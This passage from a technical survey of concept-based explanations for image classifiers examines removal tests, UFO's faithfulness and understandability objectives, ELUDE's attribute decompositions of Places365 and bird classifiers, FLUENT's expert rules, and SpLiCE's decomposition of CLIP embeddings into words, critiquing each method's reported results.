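A decomposition also implies how much the score would drop without a given concept. In the worked example, IBD assigns 3 points to "sofa", while splitting the activations instead of the weights assigns it 3.75. Removing the activation vector's component along the "sofa" direction turns (2, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 1) and lowers the score from 14 to 8. This drop of 6 is larger than either prediction because the "cushion" direction overlaps with "sofa", so the removal also takes away some of the evidence for "cushion". Anyone running a removal test therefore has to specify what they remove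 and run the network on what remains.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) describes a test without that second step. The test approximates a CLIP score as a sum of concept terms, subtracts the largest terms, and measures how far the sum falls. The sum must fall by the total of the subtracted terms, even if CLIP's own score depends on something else entirely.

Removal tests also need a control, since removing almost anything can harm a prediction. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a bird classifier's accuracy fell from 76.46 to 7.58 percent when the researchers removed the concepts that contributed most to each prediction. It fell to 27.24 percent when they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts with positive contributions. Random removal thus accounts for about 49 of the 69 points lost, and the remaining 20 are the evidence that the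 ranking of concepts was informative.

Other researchers delete concepts one after another, from most to least important, and look for a steep fall. *FaCT* (2025) used this test on 50 ImageNet classes to compare ways of ranking concepts. The replacement for the deleted part can distort such comparisons. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem for heatmap methods, which score better if they internally use the same replacement as the test.

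An alternative is to edit the photograph. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) reports an experiment that removed concepts from images and measured how much the concept's importance score and the probability of the class fell. The rank correlation between the two drops was 0.656, where 1 would mean that both put the removals in the same order. Importance scores were therefore a useful but imperfect guide to which concepts the classifiers depended on.

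### Perfect accuracy with the wrong concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested concept directions on *Elements*, a set of synthetic images of shapes with known colours and textures. The task was to identify objects of 36 possible kinds, such as red striped squares. They learned the concept directions from very different images, such as abstract patterns. The concept scores were 98 percent accurate on those images but only 77 percent accurate on the task images.

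A classifier trained on these concept scores still got every object right. The researchers then replaced it with the correct rule, which counts an object as a red striped square only if its scores indicate that it is red, striped and square. Accuracy fell to 21 percent, compared with about 3 percent for guessing. The trained classifier had evidently learned to use information in the scores that was unrelated to the concepts they were named after.

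Mistakes in the concept labels don't always have this effect. When the researchers flipped a random 25 percent of the correct labels before training, the correct rule still reached 98 percent, because random errors largely cancel out. With labels from CLIP, it reached 54 percent. If a labelling model applies "boat" to every image that contains water, the error is consistent, and training builds it into the concept direction.

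Schmalwasser and colleagues use "faithful" to mean that the concept scores match the concepts present in the image. Such a match, like an accurate probe, does not show that the network uses those concepts. An explanation can correctly attribute part of a prediction to "striped" only if the scores detect stripes and the network uses them.

### UFO: two maps and a grid of objectives

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, turned these competing aims into explicit training objectives. They treat the network as two functions: f turns an image x into an activation vector, and g turns that vector into the outputs. Their explanation replaces g with two maps. The first, h_conc, turns the activation vector into concept scores, and the second, h_pred, turns the concept scores into outputs. The explanation is faithful to the extent that

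h_pred(h_conc(f(x))) ≈ g(f(x))

Both maps are linear in the main experiments. UFO fits them on a probe dataset by minimising

λ₁ L_mimic + λ₂ L_align

The mimicry loss L_mimic penalises differences between the explanation's output and the network's. The alignment loss L_align ties the concept scores to their names by penalising scores that disagree with the annotators' labels. Another penalty shrinks the least useful concepts to zero until only K remain. K is set to 16 or 32 because earlier work suggested that people cannot reason with many more.

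The analyst chooses how closely the explanation should mimic the network and how it should express the concepts.

| Code | Requirement |
|---|---|
| FFF | Match the full output on every possible image |
| FF | Match the full output on the probe images |
| F | Match only the predicted class on the probe images |
| UUU | Express each concept as present or absent, using the annotators' labels |
| UU | Express each concept as a probability |
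| U | Express each concept as any number |

Ramaswamy and colleagues set FFF aside as intractable because it would require fitting an explanation to every possible image. They try to place earlier methods in the six remaining combinations. ELUDE, their earlier method for reproducing predictions from attribute labels, belongs to UUU and F, while ordinary concept bottleneck models belong to U and FF.

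They assign IBD to UU and FF, which is not quite right. They describe its directions as orthogonal, but the original 2018 method does not require this, which is why it has to refit its coefficients whenever it adds a concept. IBD also multiplies its coefficients by unrestricted dot products rather than probabilities, so U would be a better fit. It approximates the weights of the last layer directly, so a zero residual would reproduce the class score on every image. IBD is therefore an attempt at FFF, but its large residuals show that it falls well short.

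### Testing the trade-off

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a ResNet-18 trained on the Places365 scenes, using ADE20k, one of the image collections in Broden, as the probe dataset. They used 11,839 images to fit the explanations and 3,947 each for choosing settings and testing. They dropped concepts found in fewer than 20 training images, which left 309, and then removed concepts strongly correlated with others. The network's task had three versions: indoor or outdoor, 16 groups of scenes, and individual scenes, of which they explained the 20 most common in the probe images. The explanations used 16 concepts for the first version and 32 for the others.

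They report the average L2 distance between the explanation's output and the network's, so lower numbers are better.

| How the explanation expresses concepts | Indoor/outdoor, FF | Indoor/outdoor, F | 16 groups, FF | 16 groups, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present or absent (UUU) | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| Probability (UU) | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
| Any number (U) | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

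For individual scenes, present-or-absent labels gave 4.12 under FF and 60.43 under F, while unrestricted numbers gave 2.20 and 23.80.

The paper concludes that making an explanation easier to understand makes it less faithful. The FF results partly support this. Unrestricted numbers gave the closest match for both tasks in the table and beat present-or-absent labels for individual scenes. But probabilities, which the paper ranks as harder to understand than simple labels, did worse than those labels on the indoor/outdoor task (6.79 compared with 4.20).

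The F results fit the claimed trade-off less well. Unrestricted numbers were the worst choice for indoor/outdoor and only the second best for the 16 groups. Probabilities, which are in the middle of the scale of understandability, were the best choice for both.

As the paper also predicts, FF explanations match the output better than F explanations in every comparison above except one. For indoor/outdoor with probabilities, the explanation trained to match the full output was further from it (6.79) than the one trained only on the predicted class (5.00). The fitting probably went wrong, since an explanation should not do worse on its own objective than one trained for something else.

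The large F distances may also exaggerate how bad those explanations are. The paper describes them as distances between distributions, but two probability distributions can never be more than √2, or about 1.41, apart. The distances are presumably between raw scores instead. Training an explanation only on the predicted class doesn't teach it the right size for the scores, since scores of 50 and 40 pick the same class as scores of 5 and 4. The paper has no corresponding table of class agreement, which is the measure that F explanations are trained to improve.

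Unrestricted scores may do well under FF for reasons unrelated to the named concepts. The indoor/outdoor network has two outputs, and the explanation has 16 concept scores to match them with. If the network's outputs are linear in its activations, h_conc could copy the two class scores into two of the concept scores, and h_pred could pass them on unchanged. The explanation would then match the network perfectly even though the concept names were meaningless. The same is possible with 32 concepts for 16 groups or 20 scenes. Only the alignment loss discourages this, and the researchers chose its weight by how well the resulting explanation reproduced the network on the validation images, which doesn't measure whether the concepts are accurate. Ramaswamy and colleagues themselves suggest that unrestricted scores and probabilities may carry information about other, unlabelled concepts, so some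 of the apparent gain in faithfulness could be leakage.

In UFO, "understandable" refers to an explanation's format, and the researchers did not test whether people understood the explanations. Colin and colleagues tested this for heatmaps with 1,150 participants. Participants studied images with a classifier's predictions and explanations, then tried to predict its answers for new images without explanations. Heatmaps helped on some tasks. On photographs of huskies and wolves, participants who had seen explanations from the best method were about a third more accurate than those who had seen none. On a harder set of images, half of which the classifier got wrong, none of the six methods tested helped. The researchers found that no measure of faithfulness seemed to predict when a method would be useful. These results may not carry over to named concepts, but they are a reason to doubt that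 a more faithful explanation, or one in a simpler format, necessarily helps people more.

### When explanations disagree

The choice of objective strongly affects which concepts an explanation contains. For each class, Ramaswamy and colleagues took the ten concepts with the largest coefficients in absolute value and counted how many each pair of their six explanation types had in common. The median was 1 for individual scenes and for the 16 groups, and 2 for indoor/outdoor. In the indoor/outdoor case, any two sets of ten drawn from the same 16 concepts would share at least four, so the explanations must have selected different concepts to begin with.

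Part of this disagreement arises because the researchers removed correlated concepts separately for UUU, UU and U, so these explanations did not all start from the same list. But the objective affects the explanation even with the same list. With present-or-absent labels, the main concepts for "bedroom" were "bed", "building" (with a negative coefficient) and "pillow" when the explanation matched the full output, but "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan" when it matched only the predicted class.

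The choice of concepts also depends on how the coefficients are restricted. When Ramaswamy and colleagues compared IBD with a similar version of UFO that allowed negative coefficients, the two generally had no concepts in common. For "bedroom", IBD's concepts included "headboard", "pillow" and "eiderdown", while UFO's list began with "grandstand", "coffee maker" and "doorframe". IBD's list is more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

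Two explanations can also disagree without either being less accurate. Suppose the vocabulary in the worked example also contains "armchair", with direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). The named part of the "living room" weights, (3, 2, 0), then has at least two exact decompositions with positive coefficients:

1.5 × sofa + 2.5 × cushion

0.33 × sofa + 3.33 × armchair

Both decompositions leave the same residual and give the same named score for every image, so named share, class agreement and output match cannot distinguish them. But a reader would conclude from the first that the network detects cushions, and from the second that it detects armchairs.

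Similar disagreements arise when a network learns to use a vocabulary during training. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports results for two models trained on separate lists of concepts from GPT-3. The lists contained 4,523 and 4,380 concepts, and accuracy on ImageNet was almost identical, at 71.95 and 71.89 percent. But the concepts behind individual predictions, and their weights, could differ considerably. Both explanations could be right, since each describes a different model. For a single trained network, an analyst choosing between "cushion" and "armchair" would have to change the image, for example by removing the cushions and leaving the armchairs, and see how the score changes.

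## How much of a network's predictions attribute labels reproduce

Concept scores computed from a network's activations can carry more information than their names suggest. ELUDE ("explanation via labelled and unlabelled decomposition"; Ramaswamy et al., 2022) avoids this problem by using yes/no labels from human annotators. It uses labels such as "bed: present" and "sink: absent" to predict which class the network will choose for an image, then adds unnamed features for what the labels miss. The named share here is the fraction of test images for which the prediction from labels alone matches the network's class.

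People assign the labels, so the named part of the explanation never uses the network's activations. A high share of reproduced predictions shows that a photograph's attributes predict the network's answer, but the network may have reached it another way. If a network recognised outdoor scenes by their brightness, the label "sky" would still predict most of its answers. To apply the explanation to a new photograph, someone also has to label it first.

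### Attributes first, unnamed features second

For an image x, let A(x) be a list of zeros and ones, one for each attribute, let f(x) be the activation vector of the penultimate layer, and let ŷ be the class that the network predicts. ELUDE first looks for a matrix W_A, which holds one weight for every pair of attribute and class, by minimising

Σ CE(ŷ, W_Aᵀ A(x)) + λ ‖W_A‖₁

over the probe images. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the explanation gives a high probability to the network's class. The other term, an L1 penalty, adds up the absolute sizes of all the weights. It drives many of them to exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short. Unlike Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), ELUDE allows negative weights, so "sky" can count against "kitchen".

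ELUDE then freezes W_A and looks for matrices U and V that minimise

Σ CE(ŷ, W_Aᵀ A(x) + (UᵀV)ᵀ f(x))

U has r rows, where r is the rank. Each row is a direction in activation space, so U turns the activation vector into r unnamed features. V holds the weights used to add these features to the class scores.

Suppose the attribute weights give "bedroom" 2 points for a bed and "kitchen" 2 points for a sink. A bedroom photograph that shows only a wardrobe scores 0 for both classes. If the network still predicts "bedroom", U can include a direction that separates such images from kitchens, and V can weight that direction positively for "bedroom" and negatively for "kitchen".

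If ELUDE fitted both parts at once, it could match the network without explaining anything, by copying the network's last layer into the unnamed part and setting every attribute weight to zero. ELUDE therefore fits the attributes first, which credits them with everything they can predict, including predictions that the unnamed features could have made just as well. It also limits the rank of the unnamed part, because an unrestricted one could be as hard to understand as the layer it replaces.

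To choose r, Ramaswamy and colleagues find the smallest rank at which unnamed features alone can mimic the network. They then subtract the number of attributes with non-zero weights from this rank and set r to a nearby power of 2. The subtraction is based only on the rule of thumb that each attribute makes one unnamed direction unnecessary.

### Two, sixteen and 365 classes

Ramaswamy and colleagues applied ELUDE to a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, with ADE20k as the probe dataset. For the two simpler tasks, they used a vocabulary of the 112 objects and parts that appear in at least 150 of the training images. For the 365 individual scenes, they used the same 660 concepts as IBD.

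| Network's task | Reproduced by attributes alone | Ceiling | Reproduced with unnamed features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 95.7% (6 attributes) | 97.7% | Not needed |
| 16 groups of scenes | 46.2% (29 attributes) | 78.0% | Over 70% with 4, over 75% with 8 |
| 365 scenes | Plotted, but not stated as a number | Not stated | Over 65% with 32, over 70% with 64 |

The explanation for indoor and outdoor scenes has weights towards "outdoor" of +2.14 for sky, +1.44 for tree and +0.87 for building, and weights towards "indoor" of −1.59 for floor, −1.32 for wall and −0.61 for ceiling. Leaving aside any constant term, a photograph of a room with a floor, walls and a ceiling scores −3.52. If the sky and a tree are visible through the window, the score rises to +0.06, which is narrowly outdoor. The labels are yes/no, so they don't record that the sky fills only a small part of the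 picture.

According to the paper's appendix, the network predicted 121 of the 365 scenes more than 25 times each on the ADE20k images. For 46 of these 121, including "arcade", "berth" and "hotel, outdoor", the attributes alone never produced the right answer. The attributes reproduced more than 80 percent of the network's predictions for only eight scenes: home office, bedroom, kitchen, dining room, bathroom, highway, street and skyscraper. Most of these are everyday scenes with characteristic contents that annotators are likely to mark.

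### The ceiling set by the probe dataset

To find the ceiling, which they call an upper bound, the researchers trained a new linear layer on the activations of the ADE20k images to match the network's predictions. The network's own last layer is also a linear layer on these activations, and it matches those predictions every time. The ceiling therefore measures how much of that layer can be relearned from about 12,000 images collected for another purpose. Relearning gets harder with more classes because there are fewer examples of each.

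For the 16 groups, the attributes fail to reproduce 53.8 percent of predictions. Of these 53.8 points, 22.0 can't be attributed to the vocabulary, because even the full activation vector, fitted to the same images, fell that far short. The other 31.8 points are the gap between the attributes and the ceiling set by the full vector. The attributes reach 59 percent of that ceiling, compared with 98 percent for indoor and outdoor scenes.

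The choice of probe images also affects which attributes appear in an explanation. In *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a similar attribute-only explanation to the same Places365 network twice, once with probe images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal. The explanation of "ice hockey arena" used grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", "dog" was important only with Pascal, where 12.0 percent of the images contain a dog, compared with 0.5 percent in ADE20k.

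### What the 46.2 percent consists of

The percentage of the network's predictions that the attributes reproduced varies widely across the 16 groups, which the overall figure does not show. The table gives the percentage for each predicted group.

| Group | Reproduced | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Home/hotel | 99.0% | bed, sky, sink |
| Commercial buildings/towns | 93.5% | building, skyscraper, wall |
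| Water/ice/snow | 60.6% | wall, building, floor |
| Forest/field/jungle | 40.2% | wall, floor, building |
| Workplace | 14.2% | sky, tree, bed |
| Shopping/dining | 12.4% | sky, shelf, person |
| Cultural/historical | 6.5% | floor, building, car |
| Cabins/gardens/farms | 4.7% | floor, tree, plant |
| Outdoor transport | 3.2% | floor, wall, car |
| Seven other groups | 0.0% | mostly sky, wall and floor |

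Home/hotel is the only indoor group above 15 percent. The explanation must assign every scene to some group, so it presumably labels most offices, shops and museums home/hotel. It may therefore do little more than distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes and guess the most common group for each, with some further success on water and forests.

The paper gives no baseline for such guessing. ADE20k contains more images of homes and hotels than of most other groups. If the network assigned a third of the test images to home/hotel, always guessing "home/hotel" would reproduce 33 percent of the predictions without using any attributes, and the attributes would have added only 13 points. For indoor and outdoor scenes, always guessing the more common class would reproduce at least 50 percent of the predictions, although 95.7 percent is probably still far above that baseline.

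If the 16 groups in the table count equally, however common each is, the attributes reproduce an average of 20.9 percent of the predictions. A constant guess averages 6.25 percent, because it gets one group entirely right and the other fifteen entirely wrong. The attributes are therefore informative about more than the most common group, but much less so than one might conclude from the 46.2 percent.

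Some of the zeros probably arise because ELUDE fits its weights with an L1 penalty, which removed other attributes that might have distinguished these groups. For indoor sports and leisure, the only attribute with a non-zero weight is "sky", which lowers the score. No object can raise this group's score, so it is unlikely to beat home/hotel, whose score rises when a bed or a sink is present. Industrial and construction scenes share their only two attributes, floor and wall, with outdoor scenes of man-made structures.

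The researchers made that penalty strong, setting its parameter C (smaller values mean a stronger penalty) to 0.01 for the 16 groups and 0.1 for the 365 scenes. They chose each value at the point where allowing more attributes stopped improving overall agreement by much, so a weaker penalty might not have raised the 46.2 percent by many points. But the common groups dominate that overall figure, so the researchers could have missed an improvement on rare groups. The solver, liblinear, is a further problem for rare classes because it trains a separate yes/no classifier for each class instead of weighing all the classes against one another, and a rare class's classifier can be right most of the time by predicting "no".

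A later comparison also suggests that the explanations of rare groups are less certain. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues repeated the attribute fit with eight attributes per group and a different way of limiting their number. The new fit shared many attributes with ELUDE's for common groups but fewer for rare ones.

### A network built from the same attributes

Ramaswamy and colleagues also applied ELUDE to a bird classifier, a concept bottleneck model from Koh and colleagues. This is a better test of whether the vocabulary is the problem, because the model chooses among 200 species by adding up its scores for 112 bird attributes with fixed weights. ELUDE received yes/no labels for what appear to be the same 112 attributes. It used the 5,794 test photographs from CUB, split into parts for fitting, tuning and testing.

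The labels reproduced only 29.4 percent of the model's predictions, and 26.6 percent of those made by an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the same birds. Always guessing the same species would reproduce only about 0.5 percent, because the photographs are spread fairly evenly over 200 species.

The labels failed to reproduce 70.6 percent of the bottleneck model's predictions, either because they differ from the model's own attribute scores or because of the fitting. If ELUDE used those scores instead of the labels, a weighted sum of the same 112 attributes would reproduce every prediction, so neither a missing attribute nor the linear form can explain the shortfall.

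A label records only presence or absence, whereas a score can take any value. When Koh and colleagues pushed the scores towards yes or no, their model's accuracy dropped considerably. The labels for individual photographs are also noisy. Koh and colleagues instead used majority-vote labels, which are identical for all photographs of a species. With those labels, a linear fit could easily identify most species. The low figure suggests that ELUDE used the noisier labels, or that its penalty and the roughly 17 training photographs per species prevented a good fit.

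Leakage may account for some of the predictions that the labels don't reproduce. If the model's "black wings" score also contains information about wing shape, the model uses information that the word "black" does not describe, and the vocabulary is incomplete even though every score has a name. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect something like this and conclude that the labelled attributes explain less than 30 percent of the model. But the experiment cannot distinguish leakage from noisy labels, so 29.4 percent is better read as the share of predictions that these labels and this fit could reproduce.

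The researchers could also compare ELUDE's explanation with the weights the bottleneck model uses. For each species, they compared the ten most important attributes in the explanation with the ten most important in the model. On average, the two lists shared two attributes. Random lists of ten from 112 would share about 0.9, so ELUDE did better than chance, but most of its top ten attributes were not in the model's top ten.

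ELUDE's explanations of the two bird networks resemble each other more closely. For each network, the researchers counted how often each attribute was among the ten most important for a species, and listed the ten attributes with the highest counts. Nine of the ten are the same for both networks, including a buff eye, an orange bill and a swallow-like shape. If both networks usually predict the correct species, fitting attributes to their predictions is much the same as fitting attributes to the correct species labels. It would be useful to compare these explanations with one fitted to the correct labels without any network, because any resemblance would be evidence about birds, not about how a network recognises them.

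The gap between 29.4 and 26.6 percent is weak evidence that the bottleneck model relies more on attributes than the ResNet-18 does. The test set has about 1,160 photographs, which gives each figure a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the 2.8-point difference could be chance. The models differ more clearly in how many unnamed features ELUDE needed to reproduce over 80 percent of their predictions, which was 8 for the bottleneck model and 32 for the ResNet-18. (The paper's introduction gives 16 for the bottleneck model, but its main text and appendix give 8.) However, the bottleneck model's activation vector has only 112 numbers, compared with 512 for the ResNet-18, which may also make it easier to summarise in a few directions.

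### What the unnamed features contain

For the 16 groups of scenes, eight unnamed features recovered at least 28.8 points of the 31.8-point gap between the attributes and the ceiling. The activations therefore contain nearly all the missing information in a form a linear layer can read. This does not prove that the vocabulary lacked words for it. An unnamed feature could represent how much of the picture a bed fills, or a combination of shelves and counters whose weights the L1 penalty removed.

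The number of features is also hard to judge. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 32 unnamed features would be needed without attributes. Subtracting the 29 attributes leaves 3, which they round to 4, but the results for most groups levelled off only at 8. An explanation with 16 class scores can use at most 16 independent directions, so 32 cannot be a true minimum. The extra directions may have made training easier. Eight directions are few compared with the 512 numbers in the activation vector, but they are half of the 16 that could reproduce a 16-class last layer exactly.

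To see what the directions represent, the researchers looked at the images with the highest and lowest values along each one. With one or two directions, they found no recognisable theme. With four, the images with the highest values along one direction showed castle-like buildings, and those with the lowest values along another showed people eating. With eight, they also found shop windows and golf courses. "Castle-like buildings" is a plausible example of a concept missing from the vocabulary, since an annotator who labels a castle "building" leaves out what distinguishes it from an office block. The researchers suggest labelling such concepts and adding them to the vocabulary, which should make the predictions depend less on the unnamed features.

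Heatmaps offer limited support for the idea that the unnamed features respond to something other than the attributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared Grad-CAM heatmaps for the whole network with heatmaps for the unnamed part alone, using intersection over union to measure their overlap with labelled objects. The overlap averaged 8.8 percent for the whole network and 6.5 percent for the unnamed part, and was higher for the whole network on 21 of the 29 objects. The exceptions were generally backgrounds such as walls and sky.

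The names of the directions are less certain than they look in the pictures. The output depends only on the product UᵀV, so one can replace the directions in U with mixtures of them and adjust V without changing any prediction. If one direction represents castles and another represents dining, their sum and difference would work equally well in the explanation, although neither would have an obvious name. The researchers chose the names by looking at examples and did not test them on other people or on new images.

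Some directions also identify the predicted class without explaining the prediction. For the bottleneck model, one direction had images of *Geococcyx*, the roadrunner, at the top and of the scissor-tailed flycatcher at the bottom. Another had images of the rock wren at the bottom. The attributes alone had never reproduced a prediction of any of these birds. Adding a feature that means "roadrunner" makes it possible to reproduce the prediction, but does not explain how the network recognises a roadrunner.

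The directions contain more than corrections for a single task. Ramaswamy and colleagues divided the 365-scene classifier into smaller classifiers, one for each group of scenes, and kept the 14 that made varied predictions on ADE20k. They then used the directions learned for the 16 groups to complete the explanations of these smaller classifiers. These directions worked much better than random ones, but less well than directions learned for each small classifier separately. Ramaswamy and colleagues still warn against treating a small unnamed part as proof that a network is interpretable, because that part may contain important concepts.

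### Agreement with rules written by experts

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLUENT, which replaces learned attribute weights with logical rules from experts and looks for the rule that best fits a photograph. One rule identifies a green metallic sweat bee by a green head and thorax, pollen on the hind legs, no fuzzy body, and no dense hair on the hind legs. The main results measure whether FLUENT finds the correct rule or class, not whether it agrees with the network.

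The appendix reports how often the class implied by the chosen rule differs from the network's prediction. On 600 photographs of three groups of bees, the two differed for 1.5 to 36.5 percent of the images, depending on which of 12 networks was used. On artificial images with three classes and six rules, they differed for 0 to 66.7 percent in the main configuration.

These figures can't be compared with ELUDE's because FLUENT uses the network's predicted class when it chooses a rule. It scores each rule by multiplying how likely the network's prediction would be if the rule's class were correct by how well the outputs of separate concept detectors fit the rule. A version that ignored the concepts and always chose a rule for the predicted class would agree with the network on every image. The disagreement rate therefore measures how often the concepts override the network's prediction, not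 how much of that prediction they explain.

The network with 66.7 percent disagreement classified only 39.0 percent of the artificial images correctly, while the rules chosen by FLUENT implied the correct class for 85.3 percent. Because the rules were right much more often than the network, they were poor predictors of its output. Mirhaji and colleagues describe a chosen rule as an interpretation of the evidence in expert terms, not as a reconstruction of how the network decided.

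## Decomposing CLIP embeddings over a list of words

Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) learns its concept directions from photographs that people have labelled, and ELUDE needs labels for every photograph it explains. CLIP turns words and images into vectors in the same space, so the vector for the word "sofa" can serve as a concept direction without any labelled pictures of sofas.

### Words and images in one space

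CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Both produce vectors, usually called embeddings, with the same number of dimensions (512 in ViT-B/32, a common version). The embedding of an image is the activation vector to be decomposed. Training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its own caption, and lowers it between those of the image and other captions. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1.

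CLIP can sort photographs into classes without any training on those classes, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns it into a vector t_k. CLIP's prediction is the class with the largest dot product t_k · z, where z is the embedding of the image. The text vector t_k therefore does the job of a class weight vector. If c_1 to c_n are the embeddings of single words, writing

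z = s_1 c_1 + … + s_n c_n + r

splits each class score into one contribution per word and a leftover, as it does for an ordinary classifier.

The coefficients s_i describe the image and do not depend on the class, so the same list of words can serve for any classification task.

### The vocabulary and the gap between images and text

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, built such decompositions from the most frequent words and two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400m, the dataset on which most versions of CLIP were trained. They left out captions marked as unsafe and pruned the list until no two concepts had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped any phrase whose embedding was almost the average of its two words' embeddings. From what remained, they kept the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000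 most common phrases, including "coffee", "silver" and "birthday party".

Choosing words by how often they appear in captions avoids relying on experts or language models to pick the concepts. But after filtering, the list may have no words for nudity or violence, and *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) reports that CLIP's weights contain directions for both.

Word embeddings can't be used as they are, because CLIP embeds images and text in separate cones, a separation called the modality gap. Bhalla and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between two random photographs and between two random captions, but about zero between a random photograph and a random caption.

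A small example shows the problem and the remedy. Suppose the embeddings have three numbers:

| | Photograph | Word |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| Cat | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |

The first two numbers in each embedding only distinguish photographs from words, and the last distinguishes dogs from cats. No positive combination of the two words has a cosine above 0.36 with the dog photograph, because both words have 0 as their first number and the photograph has 0.8. Subtracting the average photograph, (0.8, 0, 0), from the photographs and the average word, (0, 0.8, 0), from the words removes the difference between photographs and words. After rescaling to length 1, the dog photograph and the word "dog" are both (0, 0, 1).

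SpLiCE does the same with real embeddings. It estimates the average image from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and the average word from its vocabulary. An explanation therefore describes how an image differs from the average MSCOCO photograph. When Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image, they got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics", and concluded that centring removes little information beyond the fact that the input is a picture.

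### Choosing the words for one image

Ideally, SpLiCE would find the smallest set of words whose weighted sum has a cosine of at least 1 − ε with the image, for some small ε. Searching all subsets of 15,000 concepts is impractical, so it minimises

‖s_1 c_1 + … + s_n c_n − z‖² + 2λ (s_1 + … + s_n)

with no s_i below zero. This is a non-negative lasso, and the penalty is the L1 penalty that ELUDE uses. Unlike IBD's greedy search, a solver can find the minimum of this formula reliably.

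With a single word, the best coefficient is c · z − λ, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 0.2, a word whose dot product with the image embedding z is 0.5 gets a coefficient of 0.3, and a word with a dot product of 0.15 gets zero. With many words, a word gets a positive coefficient only if its dot product with the part of z that the other words don't account for is greater than λ. So a larger λ gives a shorter list and a larger residual. The penalty also makes all the coefficients too small, so after adding the average image embedding back in, SpLiCE rescales the result to length 1.

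The main experiments used 5 to 20 words per image, and Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30. They required positive coefficients for the same reason Zhou and colleagues did in IBD, and they tested part of this reasoning by checking whether CLIP places opposites in opposite directions. If it did, a negative coefficient for "day" could stand for "night". But 71 pairs of opposites had an average cosine of 0.14 after centring, far from the −1 of opposite directions. Words and their negations, such as "striped" and "not striped", had an average cosine of 0.61. A negative coefficient for a word therefore has no clear meaning in CLIP's space.

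Many of the lists are informative. Images of curly-coated retrievers, which are black dogs with curly fur, decompose into "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". The list for monarch butterflies includes "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the butterfly photographs in the ImageNet validation set do contain purple flowers. For the class "kimono", "doll" was the seventh most common concept, although every photograph showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or its captions. Another possibility is that "doll" was the closest available word for something else in the pictures, a problem that also arose with IBD's "airplane" for crosswalks.

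### When a sum of words should work

Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions under which an image embedding is exactly a short sum of concepts:

- Each image or text contains few concepts.
- CLIP's embeddings depend only on these concepts, and on nothing else, such as lighting, camera orientation or the choice between synonyms.
- The embedding is linear in the concepts, so the embedding of several concepts is the sum of their separate embeddings, weighted by how prevalent each is.
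- An image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding.

The proof uses linearity to write the embedding of an image with concepts in amounts ω_1 to ω_k as a sum of ω_i times an image vector for concept i. Most of the amounts are zero because the image contains few concepts. The match between encoders then lets the proof replace each image vector with the corresponding text vector. The last step needs a fifth condition, given in the appendix, that the embedding of a single word is the text vector of its concept. Under these assumptions, a short decomposition exists whose coefficients are the true amounts. The proof doesn't rule out other short decompositions with different words, and the researchers don't claim that the conditions hold exactly.

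They tested linearity by placing one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right, embedding the combined image, and fitting the result as a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings.

| Source of the pairs | Weights | Cosine with the true embedding |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | 0.48 and 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.45 and 0.42 | 0.75 |
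| MIT States images | 0.48 and 0.45 | 0.76 |
| MSCOCO captions, joined end to end | 0.59 and 0.47 | 0.88 |

The weights are close to one half, as they would be if CLIP averaged its inputs. A cosine of 0.76 means that the sum covers only 0.76², or about 58 percent, of the squared length, and 0.88 means about 77 percent. If all photographs had a similarity of 0.3 to one another, the sum of two unrelated photographs' embeddings would reach a cosine of about 0.37, so the result is well above chance. Some of the shortfall may come from shrinking the pictures and leaving half of the canvas blank. But the test uses two separate pictures side by side, whereas SpLiCE also has to separate "black" from "dog" when both describe the same animal.

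### Similar predictions from a different vector

To test whether the words retain the information CLIP needs, Bhalla and colleagues replaced each image embedding with its reconstruction from words and reran the zero-shot classification.

| Image collection | Words per image | Accuracy with CLIP's embedding | Accuracy with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 20–35 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SUN397 | 20–35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
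| Caltech101 | 20–35 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| VOC 2007 | 20–35 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 0.750 | 0.768 |
| MIT States | 512 | 0.469 | 0.474 |
| ImageNet | 512 | 0.552 | 0.552 |

With a readable number of words, accuracy falls by between zero and nine percentage points. The paper calls this loss minor, which is fair for three of the four datasets. The exception is VOC 2007, where accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.83. (CLIP's published accuracy on VOC 2007 is also 0.83, but the proper baseline is the 0.92 that the researchers got when they ran CLIP themselves.) The loss disappears with 512 words, but a list of that length is as long as the embedding it replaces.

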